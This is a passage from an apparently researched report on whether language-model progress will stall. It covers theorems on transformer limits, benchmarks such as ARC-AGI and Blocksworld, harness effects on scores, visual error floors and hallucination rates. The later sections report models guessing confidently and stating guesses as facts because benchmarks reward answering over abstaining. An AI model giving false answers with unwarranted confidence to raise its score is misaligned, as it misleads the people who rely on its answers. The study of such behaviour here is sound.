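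They can't solve more than that, because an ordinary computer could run all of the model's passes in polynomial time. To prove that they can solve as much, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, then looks back to what the machine last wrote there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report that ordinary attention can simulate most such variants.

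A transformer that writes about log n steps for an input of n tokens, or ten steps for 1,000 tokens, is still limited to TC0. It can track the five objects if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. A change of architecture could also help. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so take more sequential steps without writing anything down.

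Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer polynomially many times is probably intractable in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes n² steps would need 100 million written steps for a 10,000-token input, about 400 times as much text as a 256,000-token window can hold. Better training cannot always shorten the reasoning, either. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues that proves minimum numbers of written steps for several ordinary algorithmic problems, though only for transformers with a simplified form of attention. A later section covers the practical demands of long reasoning.

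A harness can do some of the computation for a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If a transformer could always solve this problem with only a short chain of thought, the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 would be equal. But a simple search program can solve it by querying the model only about whether one point links directly to another. For a network of 100 points, the program makes at most 10,000 queries and needs to store little more than 300 bits.

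### What a model can express and what it learns

All these positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer for the purpose, while a developer has to start from random weights and improve them using examples.

Theorists have proved that training succeeds on certain problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves this for reasoning that also works on problems longer than those in the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can teach a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data.

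The difficulty of the training problems could affect what a model learns. A model that starts out getting each step right half the time would complete the earlier 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. It would complete a two-step task one time in four. A developer who trains only on hard problems might conclude that the model is incapable of something it would have learned to do from a mixture of easy and hard ones.

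Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate its theorems to the behaviour of trained models. For now, the TC0 theorem is weak evidence of limits on a model that can write out its reasoning, and the theorem about P is equally weak evidence that the next training run will teach a model to plan or to do good research.

### Proofs that every model must make errors

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a much broader claim. They describe five limits that they say scaling can't overcome:

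- **Hallucination:** every model must give false answers to some questions.
- **Context compression:** models make good use of much less text than their context windows can hold.
- **Reasoning degradation:** training to predict text rewards plausible continuations more than valid inferences.
- **Retrieval fragility:** when a model looks things up, it has room for only a few documents, and the search may return the wrong ones.
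- **Multimodal misalignment:** in models that process both text and images, the text dominates training and the visual side learns less.

The main proof about hallucination is a diagonal argument, a technique that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. The proof starts with a list of all the models and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

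The logic is valid, but the proof constructs its correct answers to disagree with the models. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about chemistry or history. The constructed answers are also computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model errs on infinitely many questions, but their proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof still establishes only one error per model. The claim is true, and assigning infinitely many questions to each model would prove it.

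Their next theorem uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model that always answers yes or no made only finitely many mistakes, correcting them with a finite table would produce an algorithm that Turing proved impossible. Any such model must therefore be wrong infinitely often. But the theorem doesn't cover a model that can say "I don't know", which could avoid false answers by leaving some questions open. Real models often guess instead, for reasons discussed in the section on persistent errors.

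Both theorems also apply to people. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, that person can be added to the list of models. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human minds do something no computer can, but this is a minority view. No mathematician has a method that settles the halting problem for every program. Mohsin and colleagues say that their diagonal results hold for any architecture and any training procedure. The results are therefore not evidence for a stall, since a new kind of model would have the same limit. If superintelligence required never making such errors, it would be impossible rather than delayed.

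Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited unrelated facts, such as the birthdays of everyone who has ever lived. This is true, but it is also true of brains and libraries. They try to calculate how much training data such facts require, but their formula is far too pessimistic for error-free data. For a million yes-or-no facts, an allowed error of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, it gives about 180 billion examples if its unspecified constant is one. But if each fact is equally likely to come up, about 18 million examples are enough for a 99 per cent chance of seeing every fact at least once, and a model that remembered them all would make no errors. The theorem doesn't measure the real difficulty of learning facts that rarely appear in the training text.

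The remaining four limits are more specific to current models, so they could support the case for a stall. But Mohsin and colleagues don't prove that these limits are permanent. They derive some of them from details of today's designs, such as how a model encodes each token's position, and they suggest remedies, including sparser attention and more training on rarely used positions.

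## Which supposed limits of language models have already fallen?

The theorems don't establish what trained models will be able to do, so the argument that progress will stall has to rest on experiments. Critics have pointed to many tasks that models failed at and argued that scaling would not help. Models have since overcome several of these supposed limits, though sometimes because of a new training method or better software around the model rather than greater size.

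### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They gave awards to 11 tasks. In one, the model had to end a sentence with a particular word, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow". In another, the prompt redefined pi as 462 and the model had to give the first digit of pi. Larger models know the proverb and the real value of pi better, so they were more likely to answer "fonder" and 3.

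Jason Wei, Najoung Kim, Yi Tay and Quoc Le soon tested Google's PaLM on the same 11 tasks. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Scores fell with size and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task, such as completing the proverb, and score worse than chance. The largest models can do the real task. A worked example in the prompt, or a chain of thought, helped further.

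Another of the 11 tasks was to judge from the odds whether someone had been right to take a bet, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. OpenAI's models got worse at this as they grew, until GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

A more recent paper, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), attributes some inverse scaling to the prompt. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. The small models did better than the large ones on 115 of them, or 7.7 per cent. Hakim thought the large models were making mistakes because their answers were too long, so he told seven of the models to keep their answers short, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy on these 115 problems rose from about 40 to 66 per cent, while the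 small models' fell from 84 to 81. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems, but the gap did not shrink on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Some of this improvement is probably an artefact of how Hakim chose the 115 problems. He picked them because large models had failed them under one particular prompt, so almost any other prompt would be likely to help large models more than small ones. The results still show that the way researchers ask a question can make performance fall with scale, but they don't show that this explains the falling performance on the contest's 11 tasks, which Hakim did not test.

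### Planning with blocks

Planning was a more serious candidate for a missing ability, because an AI that can't plan can't do much research. The standard test is Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about stacking blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on top of A, B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A careless planner moves C out of the way and puts A on B, achieving half the goal, but then has to take A off again to get B onto C. The right plan is to put C on the table, B on C, and then A on B.

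In June 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Blocksworld as evidence that language models might be incapable of fully general reasoning. Larger models did better on the ordinary puzzles, but even the largest scored close to zero when researchers renamed the blocks and actions so that a model could not rely on examples it had seen. The post argued that if neither scaling nor tools could fix this, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years were less plausible. Its author gave a 65 per cent chance that the current architecture, with tools, would get as far as original AI research.

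The post also mentions a simpler explanation, from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the models were just unreliable. Small error rates ruin long plans, as in the earlier 20-step task, and scaling should reduce those errors. The disguises also made the problems hard to follow. Some used English words in ways that made no sense, so that one object could "feast" another, and others used random strings of letters that a person would struggle with too.

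Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, who had published much of the earlier evidence against language models, tested it on 600 ordinary puzzles and 600 disguised ones. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, compared with 62.6 per cent for the best earlier model. It solved 52.8 per cent of the disguised puzzles, while no earlier model had reached 5 per cent. A note was then added at the top of the LessWrong post saying that these results should move people "significantly toward LLMs being capable of general reasoning".

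Long plans were still difficult for o1-preview, which solved only 23.6 per cent of puzzles that needed 20 steps or more. A conventional planning program solves such puzzles easily. For a 30-step plan, a 23.6 per cent success rate corresponds to about 95 per cent per step, so the remaining failures look much more like unreliability than a missing ability. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, across a range of domains. GPT-5 still did worse when the problems were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in older studies.

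### From ARC puzzles to games without rules

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the nonprofit that now runs the tests. According to the LessWrong post, Chollet believed in 2024 that language models only match patterns they have seen and would never do the work of AI researchers, however far developers scaled them.

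For years the scores fitted this view. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7 per cent, and a version that used 172 times as much computation on each puzzle scored 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By June 2026 the best model scored 89.2 per cent on that set, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

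ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the earlier puzzles with 135 small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several of them. In one, a button turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy a pattern by turning the container the right way before each dip. By its sixth move Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both buttons did, but it never worked out how to use them together. In a different game it beat the first level in 37 moves by luck, while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept this theory on the second level and got stuck. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't commit to it, and kept comparing one game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

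The scoring is severe. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took and squares the result, with the score capped at 100 per cent. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. The baseline comes from one of the best human players, so ordinary people don't get full marks either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

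In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement was very rapid:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
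| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5 might have done better with more reasoning effort, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to test it at only one level, below the maximum. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, raised the possibility that the low scores would be of only historical interest once models had better memory or more skill with unknown rules. Astra scored 99.9 per cent eight weeks after GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent.

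### Why the harness changed the score so much

The two columns differ mainly in how much of its earlier work the model can see. OpenAI examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and found that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

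OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. Neither setting gives the model any information about the public games, but with both on, GPT-5.6's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

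ARC Prize then began to publish results for both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's also preserves its reasoning. Astra scored higher in OpenAI's harness, and the whole test cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. In OpenAI's harness, the effort setting made little difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent there even with effort set to none.

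Constantin's title overstates the case. GPT-5.6 had much the same advantages in OpenAI's July test and still scored only 38.3 per cent. In the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, so the model must have improved a lot. But Constantin is right that the popular comparison of 7.8 with 99.9 per cent mixes two tests.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The provider's harness is more informative about whether language models lack an ability, because customers use the models that way, and a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also do badly. Chollet accepts settings that are open to all users and were not made for the test, as long as the testers report them and their cost. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said such settings could still make comparisons between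 providers less equal.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra seems to have done what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could not. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

### Long tasks

The best-known evidence that models lose their way on long tasks also came from a game. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. The model got further than any earlier Claude model, winning three of the eight badges, but it spent about three days wandering around one cave. It misread the screen, lost track of where it had been and relied on its own mistaken notes.

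Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after about 800 hours. Its harness gave it far more help than Claude's, including map information taken directly from the game's memory, so the result did not show that Gemini could see or navigate better than Claude. More recent successes are stronger evidence of the models' own abilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The model may have learned from the many Pokémon guides online, but it also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended.

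METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve to show how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that rate is 50%. In March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about one hour and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

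That estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. But even 6 hours would mean the horizon had doubled every four or five months since Claude 3.7.

A model with a 14.5-hour horizon succeeds on only about half of tasks that long, so it can't be relied on to work alone for two working days. Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, an agent with this horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 13 minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The horizon is still growing and has no known ceiling, but it remains a limit.

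### What removed the limits

Scale alone clearly helped in only one of the four cases, the Inverse Scaling Prize, where PaLM was a bigger model with more training. For Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-1, the main cause of progress was reinforcement learning that taught models to use a long chain of thought. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 also scored 12 percentage points higher when given more time to think, with 172 times as much computing per puzzle.

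For ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon, the causes of progress are harder to separate because models and harnesses improved together. Small, cheap models still do badly at ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, scored 2.8 per cent in October. But great size may not be essential. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.6 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and its weights don't change while it plays. Frieder attributes its performance to many small choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

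This record partly supports the critics. Most of these limits did fall to something other than a larger network, and in March 2026 ARC Prize still said that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code to solve puzzles are a victory for his side, which has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. But these additions worked on top of the transformer, and none required the kind of new architecture that people who argue for a long stall usually have in mind.

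### Whether the remaining limits will fall too

Cases like these have led many people to doubt claims that language models can never do X. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes a recurring pattern, "eg in much of Gary Marcus's writing", in which someone makes such a claim and the next model does X, and concludes that these claims deserve scepticism by default.

Four fallen limits can't show how often limits fall, because they were chosen for having fallen. A fair estimate needs a list fixed in advance, such as the Inverse Scaling Prize or the ARC series. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, performance on six of 11 tasks began to rise with about five times the compute. All three ARC tests have fallen, ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, ARC-AGI-2 after at most 15 months and ARC-AGI-3 after less than six months. Neither list is a random sample, since the organisers chose tasks that models did badly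 on at the time, but both suggest that a typical claimed limit doesn't last.

Another objection is that AI systems pass tests because developers target them. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* warns of a subtler kind of overfitting, in which models know a benchmark's format and style even if they haven't seen the private puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right colours for the numbers in an ARC grid although the prompt had not mentioned colours. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams and paid nearly $1 million. One entrant trained a network of only 76 million parameters from scratch, which nobody would call generally intelligent, and it scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

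ARC Prize's results show that success on one test can be a poor predictor of success on the next. In July GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the harness, but some models still show the same pattern. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5, 81.7 and 2.6 per cent. If solving the grid puzzles in the first two tests had required the general skill that Chollet hoped to measure, these models should have done much better at the games in ARC-AGI-3.

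Targeting can't explain all of the gains. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, two months before the Inverse Scaling Prize opened, so it could not have trained the model for the contest. Slay the Spire 2 was new to GPT-5.6. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are further evidence that the gains reach well beyond benchmarks, although software can check answers in mathematics.

All four of these limits came with a clear score, which restricts what we can infer from the record more than the targeting does. Developers could use the score to find out what was wrong and often to train the model directly. They have much less to work with when an ability is hard to score, such as choosing a research question that will matter in ten years. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt a critic who points to a low score on a new puzzle, but a much weaker reason to expect quick progress on abilities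 that are hard to score.

A missing ability does not necessarily stall progress on others. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, which is roughly the delay critics predict for whichever ability they think is missing. In those years the field went from GPT-2 to models that could write working software and pass professional exams.

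## Which errors persist in larger models?

Some errors have persisted through many increases in scale. Models still misread images and state guesses as facts, and people can still trick them with specially designed inputs. Critics cite all of these as signs of a missing ability. But an error can also persist because developers trained the model in a way that encourages it, or because the test marks a right answer as wrong. In those cases, the error is poor evidence that progress will stall.

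### Questions about images that models fail at every size

In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 openly available models that answer questions about images. The models came from two Chinese families, InternVL and QwenVL, and their language networks had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks about large, detailed photographs. Typical questions are about the colour of a small object or the number of vehicles in a scene.

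Models like these convert an image into visual tokens, which the network processes together with the words of the question. Zhao and colleagues resized every image to several sizes, from 224 to 4,096 pixels on its longer side, to vary how much the models could see. They then fitted a formula with the same shape as the Chinchilla scaling law to the results of each series of models on each benchmark:

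L = E + A/N^a + B/R^b

Here L is the share of questions the model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters in the language network alone, and R is the number of visual tokens, which replaces the amount of training text.

Together the fits account for about 90 per cent of the variation in error. The error floor, E, means something different here than it does for text, because a perfect observer would correctly answer every fair question about a photograph. A floor above zero therefore suggests that either the models lack an ability or the question is unfair.

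A floor fitted to averages can hide what happens to individual questions, so Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through all the models and image sizes in a series. They did this for five series, which gave 19,890 trajectories:

| Average accuracy on the question | Share of trajectories | Gain in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 20.0% | – |
| 20% to 90% | 49.4% | 0.239 |
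| Below 20% | 30.7% | 0.014 |

The gain compares the quarter of runs that used the least computing power with the quarter that used the most. The bottom group's gain is close to zero partly because increases and decreases cancel out. The probability of the correct answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1 per cent of that group's trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8 per cent.

Small models alone don't explain the low average. In the quarter of runs with the most computing power, 85.3 per cent of the trajectories in the bottom group still had an accuracy below 20 per cent, and the group as a whole averaged 8.6 per cent. Blind guessing gets 25 per cent of four-option questions right, so the models must have kept choosing the same wrong answers. They may share a misperception, or favour a particular letter when they can't make out the detail. They may also be right about some questions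 whose official answers are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which requires the probability of the correct answer to barely change as computing power grows. Only 8 to 10 per cent of trajectories meet it.

### How far to trust the error floors

To find out which abilities the stuck questions require, Zhao and colleagues had a small language model label each question with a type of scene and a skill. They then fitted a floor to each of 33 combinations. The floor was close to zero for reading text in every type of scene, but 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite images.

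A floor of 0.78 is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. It implies that even an infinitely large model would get 78 per cent of such questions wrong, but random guessing gives an error of 75 per cent with four options and 80 per cent with five, so these models were probably doing little better than chance. As with Marín's mathematics results, scores this low can't show whether larger models are any closer to the ability.

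The fit is also weak. Model size has no effect in it, and the exponent for visual tokens is 0.05, the lowest value that Zhao and colleagues allowed. With that exponent, 400 times as many visual tokens would shrink the corresponding error by only about a quarter. The curve is so flat that the data can hardly distinguish a permanent floor from very slow progress. Other floors are uncertain too. When Zhao and colleagues repeated one of their fits on resampled images, the floor for the Qwen3-VL series on one benchmark ranged from 0.001 to 0.34.

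The results only partly support the claim that models see well enough but can't reason about what they see. By the benchmarks' own labels, 42.2 per cent of reasoning trajectories were in the bottom group, compared with 26.5 per cent of those that needed only perception. But of the six skills, recognising an object's attributes had the highest average floor, at 0.43, while reasoning about scenes averaged 0.23.

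Some of the errors came from a lack of visible detail. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied only the number of visual tokens given to an InternVL model with 8 billion parameters. With more tokens, its accuracy on V\* Bench, a test of finding tiny details in crowded scenes, rose from 53.4 to 83.8 per cent. When they first blurred the images by shrinking them to 224 pixels and enlarging them again, the same increase in tokens raised accuracy only from 46.1 to 52.9 per cent. A harness that lets a model zoom in could supply such detail without changing the network.

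The study also gave the models almost no room to think. They had to answer with a single letter in at most 48 tokens, and they always chose the most probable token. Models overcame Blocksworld and the first ARC puzzles with long chains of thought, so the study mostly measures the effects of model size and image detail without such reasoning. It included no frontier models, and its largest model had 72 billion parameters.

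Faulty questions could account for part of the bottom group. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam, contain an error. If the image benchmarks have a similar rate, many of the questions that no model answers correctly may have no correct answer among the options. About 18 per cent of the questions that all five series attempted were in the bottom group for every series, so those would be the ones to check by hand.

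### Frontier models on visual and spatial tests

The best models of late 2026 still make many visual mistakes, even when they can use tools and reason at length. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, gave them 161 tasks about scientific images in *VIALS-AA* (2026). The models could run code and inspect parts of each image. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 64 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only a point higher.

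Artificial Analysis ran every task three times and found that the top models differ from the others mainly in consistency. Weaker models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but were less likely to solve the same task all three times. Much of the gap between models is therefore in reliability, which has usually improved with scale and training.

One model has matched people on a test of spatial reasoning. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent gets about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and must produce a floor plan with the right rooms, connections and relative sizes. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both scored 0.586. Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544. Models have also made some progress in dealing with the physical world, where LeCun called current systems helpless. According to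 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic tasks in the firm's first robotics test, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79.

Other tests cover judgements that people make without thinking. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark that the startup built with the data company Scale AI. One question shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit on it. They would fit in the existing gaps, but when Elorian put the question three times each to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every answer was no. The models also described the taut chains on a horse-drawn plough as slack.

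These look like real failures, but another of Elorian's examples is more doubtful. Given a painting of a mountain track, the models had to say from which side of the frame a traveller entered. The official answer is the bottom edge, and all three models said the lower-left side. A person could easily give the same answer, so the question may make the models' vision look worse without testing it. Elorian chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

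Visual reasoning is still a plausible candidate for X, the missing ability, but the evidence that it does not improve with scale is weak. The best evidence of an error floor comes from small models that answered without reasoning, and frontier models are still improving.

### Why models guess

On factual questions, unlike visual ones, a model can always avoid a wrong answer by saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explained why models so often fail to do this.

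Part of their explanation is about pretraining. A model can learn the pattern behind some facts, such as the spelling of plurals, but it can only memorise facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on patternless facts is at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. More text helps with the facts it repeats, but it also adds new facts that appear only once.

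The errors in this result are avoidable, unlike those in the theorems from an earlier section, because later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage abstaining. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a wrong answer costs k points, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). Without a penalty, that threshold is zero. The expected scores are:

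| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

If a benchmark has no penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer even when it has a 20 per cent chance of being right, to maximise its score. If a wrong answer loses one point, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, and if a wrong answer loses three points, only above 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that models can learn to adjust to it.

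OpenAI gave an example of the problem when it announced the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and a small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but it answered 75 per cent of the questions incorrectly and almost never abstained, while the GPT-5 model answered 26 per cent incorrectly and abstained on the other 52 per cent.

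To abstain well, a model needs some measure of its own uncertainty, and there is evidence that pretraining provides one. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the two matched closely, so answers the model gave an 80 per cent probability were right about 80 per cent of the time. The match was clearly worse after the later stages of training. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the match improves as models get larger. Scale therefore seems to improve this ability, while some kinds of later training damage it.

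### How often the leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models know facts and recognise when they don't. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

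The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 90 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 4 has a hallucination rate of 60 per cent, although only 6 per cent of its responses are wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was 59 per cent at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how each model's responses divide up:

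| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 only because it has fewer of those questions to guess on. The two Gemini models answer fewer questions correctly but more often decline to guess on the rest. When Argon gives an answer, it is right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for Opus 5.5.

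Differences this large among leading models are hard to explain by a limit of scale. Other results also point to training and settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent at high reasoning effort but 4 per cent at medium effort, with the same weights. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8 per cent. That low rate alone doesn't make it reliable, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

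Google's record is the best evidence. On the original version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent in late 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts the next large model at 15 per cent. Google cut the rate by more than 70 points in under a year. It has not published how it did this. The simplest explanation is that it taught the models to abstain more often, though it may also have changed the architecture.

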